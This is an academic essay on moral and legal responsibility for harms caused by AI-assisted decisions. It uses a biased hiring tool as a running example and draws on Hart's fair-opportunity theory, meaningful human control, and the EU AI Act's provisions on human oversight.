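Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, grants that AI creates situations in which nobody deserves blame, but denies that these situations are new or threaten anything worth having. Philosophers have defended blame as a way to discourage wrongdoing, teach people to notice moral reasons, get wrongdoers to acknowledge what they did, or protest how someone has treated others. Gogoshin argues that what matters in these aims does not depend on anyone deserving blame. The debate about such situations also overlooks evidence that blaming people can do harm.

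The Cambridge chapter makes a similar point with two examples. If a recruitment algorithm ignores every woman's cover letter, a programmer may be able to repair it without being punished. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral can affirm the value of his life even if nobody is to blame. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and says people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap.

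Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than most who worry about gaps. According to Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that the gaps need be a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no sense, because people cannot, by definition, be indifferent to a gap in responsibility. Champagne may be right about the word "gap", but Königs could make the same claim with another word.

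Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply, more practically, that if designers, operators and regulators can routinely escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also look for a scapegoat. In the case of the repaired algorithm, somebody has to care enough about the missing cover letters to pay a programmer to fix the error, and a company that expects no criticism might leave it alone for years.

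The funeral example is not very convincing either, because a funeral honours the dead soldier without acknowledging that killing him was wrong. Relatives could want that acknowledgement without wanting to see anyone suffer. In the hiring case, an employer could admit that it had treated our applicant unfairly and put this right without naming a culprit. Gogoshin's argument therefore seems stronger against punishment than against the demand that someone recognise the wrong.

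### The "Accountability Horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They present a theorem according to which nobody can divide responsibility properly among individuals once AI agents are autonomous enough. A proper division has to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
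- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that person did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share exceeds some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, one AI system might diagnose a patient, a second might recommend a treatment, and a doctor might then review the recommendation and send new information back to the first system.

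Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop, and *n* the number of people and agents in it. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability condition, the shares then add up to at most

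*n* × (1 − *a*)

Completeness requires a total of 1, so a proper division is impossible if

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

In one of their examples, about financial trading, the smallest loop has three members and *a* is 0.621. The upper limit is 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is just enough to cover all the responsibility. If *a* rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.9 and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they made the agents less autonomous. The researchers also checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

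The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has to accept the foreseeability condition. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires once at a sleeping stranger and kills him. The chance of killing him was one in six, so the condition limits the man's share of the responsibility to one sixth, and since nobody else was involved, the other five sixths belong to nobody. But the man is plainly fully responsible for the death. How much people could foresee affects whether they are responsible, but it does not limit their share.

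The four conditions conflict in this example even though it contains no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a proper division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the probabilities for everyone who contributed add up to at least 1, and in the revolver case they add up to less.

The limit on foresight is also doubtful for common kinds of harm. Suppose the hiring tool gives low scores to 15 per cent of qualified people with long career breaks. If 100 such people apply and the errors are independent, the tool is almost certain to give at least one of them a low score. The provider can foresee this even though nobody can say in advance which applicants will be affected.

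Completeness also fits only some institutions. It fits the Tesla jury's percentages but not EU product liability law, under which two companies can each owe a victim the full amount. A regulator can also demand a complete explanation from both the provider and the employer, since one company's answer does not reduce what the other must explain.

Finally, the model starts with the loop already in place and assumes that people outside it have no effect on the outcomes in question. This leaves out the managers who decided to set the loop up, and they are the people who knowingly took the risk. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals.

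The theorem does not cover our original hiring tool, because the tool sends a score to the recruiter and receives nothing back. Suppose the employer replaces it with an agent that adjusts its rankings as the recruiter works. The loop now has two members, so the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's two measures of autonomy are 0.9 and 0.8, *a* is 0.72, which is above the threshold. The agent and the recruiter can then each bear at most 28 per cent of the responsibility, so at least 44 per cent falls on nobody. The result would be the same even if a manager at the provider had hidden tests showing that the agent penalised career breaks, although that manager would be an obvious person to blame.

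### The premises in the hiring case

The third premise is true of the scoring tool, which cannot understand a complaint or care about one. Whether the second is true depends on what the provider and employer knew or could have found out.

If the provider's tests showed an error rate of 15 per cent for people with long career breaks, the second premise fails, because the provider foresaw the harm and could have changed the tool, delayed its launch or given a clear warning. If the employer bought the tool despite such a warning and didn't give recruiters time to read these applications, the employer is also to blame. The recruiter's responsibility depends on what he knew and what he could have done. This is enough to show that the gap argument fails here, but not that everyone's combined blame matches the harm.

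Suppose instead that the provider never ran the test. Career breaks are common and the test is simple, so most people would say the provider should have known. Zimmerman would excuse the provider's staff unless one of them had knowingly done something wrong at some point, so the second premise could still be true. But this gap would come from a demanding theory of blame rather than from anything special about AI, since the same theory would excuse a builder who had never thought about whether his scaffolding was safe.

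Everyone might also have taken proper care. The provider tests the tool thoroughly, the employer gives the recruiter plenty of time, and he reads the applications of everyone who reports a career break. Then a supplier's routine update, which had passed every sensible test, makes the tool misread the dates in one unusual file format. Our applicant uses that format, but she has not taken a career break, so nothing prompts the recruiter to check her dates. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, nobody is culpable. But it is not obvious that anybody should be, so this case may be more like the storm than the bombing. The employer still owes her an explanation and another look at her application, and would be to blame for refusing.

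A responsibility gap is most plausible when small errors add up across many companies. Suppose 50 providers build hiring tools on the same general-purpose model, and each tool has a bias against applicants with career breaks that is too small for its provider's tests to detect. Together, the tools keep thousands of qualified people out of work. Each provider might have a reasonable excuse, and the model's developer might not know how its customers' tools treat applicants. This would be the mismatch that Da Silva describes. The providers' excuse would weaken once someone compared results across the tools, because a provider that kept selling its tool unchanged would then know it was contributing to the harm.

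## What records and oversight show about moral responsibility

Suppose investigators want to know who deserves blame for our applicant's rejection. They have the provider's technical file, both companies' logs and the employer's document assigning the recruiter to oversee the tool. They can learn a good deal from these records about what people knew and did, but blame also depends on facts that nobody has to write down.

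### What each record can show

The technical file is evidence of what the provider knew. If a signed test report gives an error rate of 15 per cent for qualified people with long career breaks, the provider can't plausibly claim ignorance. But the engineer who signed the report may have known this while the sales director, who promised customers 94 per cent accuracy, never opened the report.

Logs are evidence of what happened and who acted. For our applicant, that means the misread dates, the score and the recruiter's click.

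The oversight assignment is evidence of the recruiter's control. Together with records of his permissions and workload, it can show whether he had the power and time to stop the rejection.

None of this shows whether he understood what he was looking at. He may have passed a test on the tool's weaknesses and still not have recognised one in a real application. The records also don't show why he acted as he did. And they can't settle whether it was fair to expect him to act differently, because that is a moral judgement, not a fact that software could log.

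Criminal courts have long had similar trouble. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that it is relatively simple to show that someone had no control over their muscles, harder to show that they did not know a gun was loaded, and much harder to show that provocation had deprived them of self-control. Courts depend more on the person's own account when judging states of mind than when judging bodily movements, and they sometimes avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable person would have known or done. Investigators of the hiring decision could easily prove that the recruiter clicked, but they would find it harder to prove what he knew and hardest to prove why he clicked.

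The table compares the legal duties with the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished.

| Gap | What the legal duties contribute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Evidence of who knew about the error, who acted and who could have intervened | Whether that person understood the situation, why he or she acted, and whether it was fair to expect anything else |
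| Moral accountability | The score, the extracted dates and any reason the recruiter wrote down | Whether the written reason was his real one, and whether he can discuss it with the applicant |
| Public accountability | Files and test results that an authority can demand | Whether officials can explain a model that its own developer does not fully understand |
| Active responsibility | People with assigned duties to test, monitor and intervene | Whether they care about preventing harm or only about completing the paperwork |

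The duties probably help most with public accountability, since lawmakers designed the technical file for authorities to read. They also help with culpability, but mainly by narrowing down whom investigators should question.

### Whether accepting a role creates responsibility

Defenders of the law can make the bolder claim that assigning duties creates responsibility as well as evidence of it. Before the employer appointed an overseer, everyone could truthfully say that checking the scores was somebody else's job. Once the recruiter accepts the role, he fails in his own duty if he doesn't check them.

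Hart later called this role responsibility. A sea captain, for example, has a duty to keep the ship safe, and is responsible for its safety in this sense even while it is still in port. *Role Responsibility* (Cane, 2016) argues that in public institutions this responsibility rests on authority and power rather than physical and mental capacity. On this view, a minister may have to answer for a department's mistake because of the office they hold, even if no minister could have supervised the work personally.

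This is the best argument for the legal approach because it explains how a law can reduce the problem of many hands. If the provider and the employer give particular people real power over the tool, the applicant can take her questions to several people. Kiener even argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

If responsibility comes with power, appointing someone as an overseer doesn't always make them responsible. A recruiter who can't override a score, for example, doesn't become responsible for it just because his job description calls him an overseer.

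Having to answer for a harm does not make someone blameworthy. A captain must explain the loss of a ship even if a freak wave sank it. Similarly, a general who agrees in advance to answer for any harm that follows is not to blame for that harm just because of that agreement.

The recruiter must also have meaningfully accepted the role. Hart compared the excuses in criminal law with the conditions that can invalidate a contract, a will or a marriage, such as mistake, undue influence and coercion. In both areas, the law generally avoids holding people to something they did not really choose. The same should apply to oversight. If the employer said the tool had no known weaknesses when it did, the recruiter agreed to a much easier job than the one he got.

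Pressure raises a similar doubt. Hart accepted that the law might have to recognise extreme economic need as a further excuse, because other excuses are little help to someone who must steal to eat. Few recruiters are that desperate, and wanting to keep a job doesn't excuse everything done to keep it. Still, a recruiter who would have lost his job by refusing the role has taken on less responsibility than one who asked for it.

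Article 26 of the AI Act requires human overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. These are roughly the conditions that make it fair to hold someone responsible for a role, so an employer can reasonably expect the recruiter to answer for his work if it has provided all four, but not if it has only put his name on a form.

### Two recruiters with the same log

Hart's idea of a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing gives a more precise test. Nayfeld's *Criminal Responsibility* summarises Hart's rule as saying that the state may punish only people who broke the law, have certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey.

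Hart asked his readers to imagine criminal law without excuses. Someone who accidentally bumped into a stranger could go to prison, and nobody could plan a life that reliably avoided punishment. He preferred a "choosing system", in which people can find out the penalty for breaking the law and then decide what to do.

Hart contrasted this with Jeremy Bentham's view that punishing people who could not help what they did is wrong because threats have no effect on them, which makes the punishment wasteful. Hart replied that such punishment might be quite effective, because if courts accepted no excuses, nobody would break the law in the hope of faking one. Excuses are valuable because they protect individuals, even when this makes the law a weaker deterrent. An employer might likewise frighten its recruiters into working more carefully by disciplining anyone who approved a wrongful rejection,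 whatever the reason, but this would still be unfair to those who could not have detected the error.

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) apply the idea of fair opportunity to moral blame as well as punishment. They divide fair opportunity into normative competence, which is the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and situational control, which a person has when their circumstances allow them to use that ability. They think moral philosophers have concentrated on people's abilities and tended to ignore their circumstances.

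The circumstances matter most for overseers. The recruiter can tell a good reason from a bad one, but he may have 72 seconds for each application and no permission to override a score. A company can record facts like these, so its records can be quite good evidence that a recruiter is not to blame.

Records are worse at showing that a recruiter deserves blame. Suppose our applicant applies to two employers that use the same tool. Both give their recruiters plenty of time, full authority and a clear warning about career breaks. At each company, the log shows that the recruiter had her application open for three minutes, saw her score of 38, chose "other candidates had stronger experience" from a menu and rejected her.

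The careful recruiter read the application, noticed that she had nine years of experience, not two, and decided that five other candidates were still better. The careless recruiter spent the three minutes answering messages on his phone and then rejected her because of the score.

Both recruiters had a fair opportunity to treat her properly, so either could fairly be blamed for failing to, but only the careless one failed. By Janssen's test, the logs cannot show which recruiter was careless, because the two histories left the same record.

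Investigators would have to question both recruiters. The careful recruiter could probably explain why he preferred the other five applicants, and the log could support him by showing that he had opened their applications too. But if the investigators waited six months, he might have forgotten the woman he rejected among hundreds of applicants. The careless recruiter could read all six applications the night before his interview and invent good reasons. A written explanation from the day of the decision would be better evidence, especially if it mentioned something that appeared only in her application.

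The careless recruiter might say it never occurred to him that the score could be wrong. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, quotes a passage in which Hart defends holding people responsible for failing to think about a situation and its dangers before they act. On that view, the recruiter's excuse fails because he was able to consider whether the score was wrong and had ample opportunity to do so.

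Greenberg objects in *'But What Does that Say About Me?'* that Hart's theory does not explain why negligence reflects badly on the negligent person. The objection has little force when someone chose to look at his phone. It is stronger when a conscientious recruiter's attention slips on the 300th application of the day. He had the ability and time to read it properly, but the lapse may show very little about how much he cares.

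Another difficulty is that people may not realise they are doing wrong. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's version of the theory fails to account for such ignorance. Suppose a third recruiter reads every application carefully but sincerely believes that a career break shows a lack of commitment. He had the time, the information and the ability to reach a different view. Some people would blame him as much as someone who knew the belief was unfair, while others would blame him less because he was sincere. A training record could show that the employer had told him otherwise, but not whether he was convinced.

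### Tracking and tracing

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and campaigners supported it before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a theory that could also apply to civilian technology. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, in which a responsible person's action comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. When people act through a machine, the machine is part of that process, so it has to meet similar requirements.

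The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. It draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, according to which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The paper gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves were standing in snow, and the program did well by tracking the background rather than the animal. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

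For our hiring tool, tracking would mean at least this:

- If an applicant has nine years of relevant experience, the tool records nine, whether or not she has taken a career break.
- If she has only two, the tool records two.

The tool fails the first requirement, even though it may give the right answer for most applicants. Many systems work with probabilities, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to decide how reliable a system must be for a particular use.

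The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of lawmakers rather than its operator's, as when a self-driving car obeys the traffic rules despite an impatient passenger. They can also be bad reasons. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know can't obey the laws of war has meaningful control and is culpable. Similarly, an employer that bought the tool because it excluded people with career breaks would be in control of the discrimination.

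Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

Philosophers use "tracing" to mean following responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier decision, such as the decision to drive made by the driver with epilepsy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups of people. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should make sure before take-off that it will let him do his duty. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be responsible when it later prevents him from avoiding a crash. But he also has to trust engineers and inspectors, and responsibility may trace back to them if they let him down. Designers therefore have a duty to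 make such checks possible.

Our recruiter should likewise ask, before he starts, how often the tool makes mistakes and whether he can overrule it. If he never asks, he is partly responsible for his later helplessness. If the provider refuses to tell him, it has taken on more of the responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept that a legal duty is enough. A general might have to assess a weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the laws of war on a particular battlefield, the risk of enemy tampering and the training of its operators, and an order to do all this does not make the general able to do it. They also argue that if military commanders don't see the weapon's actions as their own, a strict duty to take responsibility may not put the weapon under meaningful human control.

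Control can also fail when the necessary knowledge exists but nobody has all of it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' concern, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what the weapon can do. In the hiring case, the engineer who signed the test report may think that rejections are the employer's business, and the recruiter may expect to answer for rejections but trust the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap in such a case. That conclusion seems premature, because the engineer may be to blame for not asking how employers would use the scores. But the example shows that every required document could exist without any one person understanding both the tool's weakness and their own responsibility for it.

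Article 14 of the AI Act overlaps with this theory only in part:

| Question | Meaningful human control | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs to understand the system? | At least one person involved in designing or using it | The people who oversee it in use |
| What must the system do? | Respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts | Allow people to oversee it effectively |
| Must anyone recognise their own moral responsibility? | Yes, the same person who understands the system | No |

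Article 14, reproduced on SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight* page, covers oversight of a system while it is in use. Meaningful human control doesn't always require such oversight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could be under control if planners gave the car a separate lane. In other cases, their theory requires more than oversight during use. A tool that penalises career breaks fails the tracking condition even if users can easily override it, although the AI Act's other articles on risk and accuracy may deal with the error.

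The Act touches on the overseer's state of mind by naming automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this unusual step. But an overseer can be aware of this tendency without accepting that they will have to answer for acting on it.

Relying on the overseer can also draw attention away from the tool. In an interview published by Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Fink warns that putting a human in the loop should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards. The tracking condition supports that warning, because closer attention from the recruiter does not make the tool read dates correctly.

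Software engineers have begun to turn these ideas into requirements they can write before building a system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) holds that accountability must stay with at least one agent with both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. It presents a table in which analysts compare what the system does with what each person does, look for possible responsibility gaps and derive an oversight requirement for each gap. In a user study, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores than those from an existing method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tested the new method on a real industrial project. The method might still have helped our provider notice that the engineer had the understanding while the recruiter had the control.

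### When the tool supplies the reasons

These theories assume that the overseer forms his own judgement. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, questions whether this happens when people work with AI. Walton, an independent researcher and founder of a company that builds AI systems, imagines a firm that trains a hiring system on its past records to predict "high performers". A recruiter reviews the system's ranked shortlist and can override it. But she never examines the idea of merit contained in the old records, so the ranking has in effect settled what makes someone worth hiring before she begins.

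The firm can easily name the person who approved each decision. But Walton finds that "authorship" is missing, by which the paper means exercising judgement over the standards a decision depends on. People can do this when they choose a system's purpose, set standards for its output, check that output, decide to act on it and stand behind the result. If nobody does, blaming the recruiter comes close to scapegoating her. Walton expects better systems to make the problem worse, because deferring to a tool with a good track record is reasonable.

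This line of thought can be taken further than Walton takes it. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people are not responsible for actions that result from brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging, because the process behind the action is not their own. If a hiring tool has shaped what a recruiter wants in a candidate, perhaps his rejection of an applicant is not imputable to him, meaning that it does not count as his own act in the way blame requires. He would then need no excuse, because he would never have become responsible. The log would not reveal this, since it would show him choosing freely.

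This conclusion goes too far. Most people get their standards from others, and a new recruiter who adopts his manager's idea of a good candidate is still responsible for applying it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result. A recruiter who knowingly relies on a score he doesn't understand is in much the same position.

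The argument is stronger when the influence is hidden, as it may have been for some participants in the American hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. Suppose the tool has gradually turned our recruiter against people with career breaks, and he would be dismayed to learn this. He could say with some justification that the preference is not really his. But if a colleague shows him the pattern in his decisions and he carries on as before, he has made the preference his own.

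Even if the recruiter is not responsible, someone else may be. Somebody at Walton's imaginary firm chose "high performer" as the target, and somebody decided that past hiring was a good guide to it. They may have given these decisions little thought, but people are commonly blamed for making important decisions thoughtlessly. Walton also rejects the idea that people stop being answerable because a machine is sophisticated or fluent. The paper is most useful for showing investigators that they should question the people who set the standards as well as the person who clicked.

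### Naming a senior manager

If the important choices happen earlier, perhaps the law should concentrate on whoever is in charge of them. Britain has done something like this in finance. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, firms must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. When a firm breaks a regulatory rule, the regulator can take action against the manager responsible for the area where it happened if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

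Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for doing too little about the risks of AI in finance, and that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority agreed to take steps. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that people in the industry thought existing ways of checking and controlling models were under strain as AI agents moved into core processes.

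By May, regulators had warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. Regulators said firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI.

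A credit-scoring tool illustrates this better than our hiring tool, because the British regime concerns financial rules. Suppose a bank's tool wrongly refuses loans to people with career breaks. A regulator could ask the manager in charge of lending whether she had requested error rates for different groups, whether anyone monitored refusals and why she had not suspended the tool. She would have had months to consider these questions, the power to act and staff to investigate for her. She would therefore have had a much fairer opportunity to prevent the harm than a recruiter gets with each application.

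Her decisions are also likely to leave better evidence. Senior managers discuss purchases in meetings, receive reports and write emails explaining what they want. If she read a warning about the error and replied that fixing it could wait until next year, investigators would know far more about her reasons than they could learn from a click.

The standard of reasonable steps has a weakness, though. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks the regime does not provide a full answer for AI, because firms sometimes use increasingly autonomous tools with the aim of replacing human decisions altogether. It may be unclear what steps a manager should take to control such a tool. A manager who had commissioned every recommended test might be blameless when an AI agent did something that none of the tests had covered. If so, the regulator should probably not discipline her merely because her name was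 on the document.

Naming a manager can also become a ritual. Thompson warned that when leaders take responsibility, the search for other people at fault often stops. An investigation should therefore start with the manager's statement of responsibilities, and an engineer who concealed a test result should still have to answer for it. The manager also cannot replace the person who deals with an individual case. She may be able to explain why the bank bought the tool, but a rejected borrower also wants to know why her own application failed.

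### Whether the law needs to settle moral responsibility

It may seem wrong to expect the law to settle moral responsibility, since courts and regulators can compensate victims, correct faulty tools and encourage companies to be careful without deciding who is morally to blame. English and American law have long punished some minor offences, such as selling adulterated milk, even when the seller took proper care.

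Hart's essay supports part of this objection. He denied that criminal liability must depend either on moral guilt or on outward conduct alone. Someone who breaks the rules protecting a state railway monopoly may have done nothing immoral in itself, but the state can still punish them fairly if they acted voluntarily. Bearing the consequences of a wrong is also different from committing it. Gardner calls the former "consequential responsibility", a term he borrows from Ronald Dworkin, and notes that the wrong may be somebody else's. An employer can have this responsibility for its recruiter's mistake without sharing the recruiter's fault.

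*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) goes further and questions whether responsibility is a good tool for analysing the moral issues around AI. It recommends a more varied moral vocabulary. In the hiring case, one could say that the tool is unfair, the recruiter is overworked and the applicant deserves another chance, without deciding who is responsible.

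The objection is right about compensation and about many fines on companies. Our applicant should not have to wait for money or a new review while philosophers and investigators work out the recruiter's state of mind.

But it is much less convincing when an individual faces punishment or dismissal. Hart required voluntary action, though not moral guilt, and his reasons for accepting excuses apply to a recruiter who could lose his career. Before dismissing or charging him, an employer or prosecutor needs to find out what he knew and whether he had a fair chance to act differently. The more severe the penalty, the less acceptable it is to rely on a log that can't show whether he was careful.

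People will also draw moral conclusions from legal records, whatever lawmakers intended. A log with a name, a time and the word "approved" looks like proof of fault, and an employer under pressure has reason to present it that way. Employers could reduce this risk by recording the recruiter's workload and the warnings he had received alongside each approval. Anyone checking who rejected our applicant would then also see the conditions he was working under.
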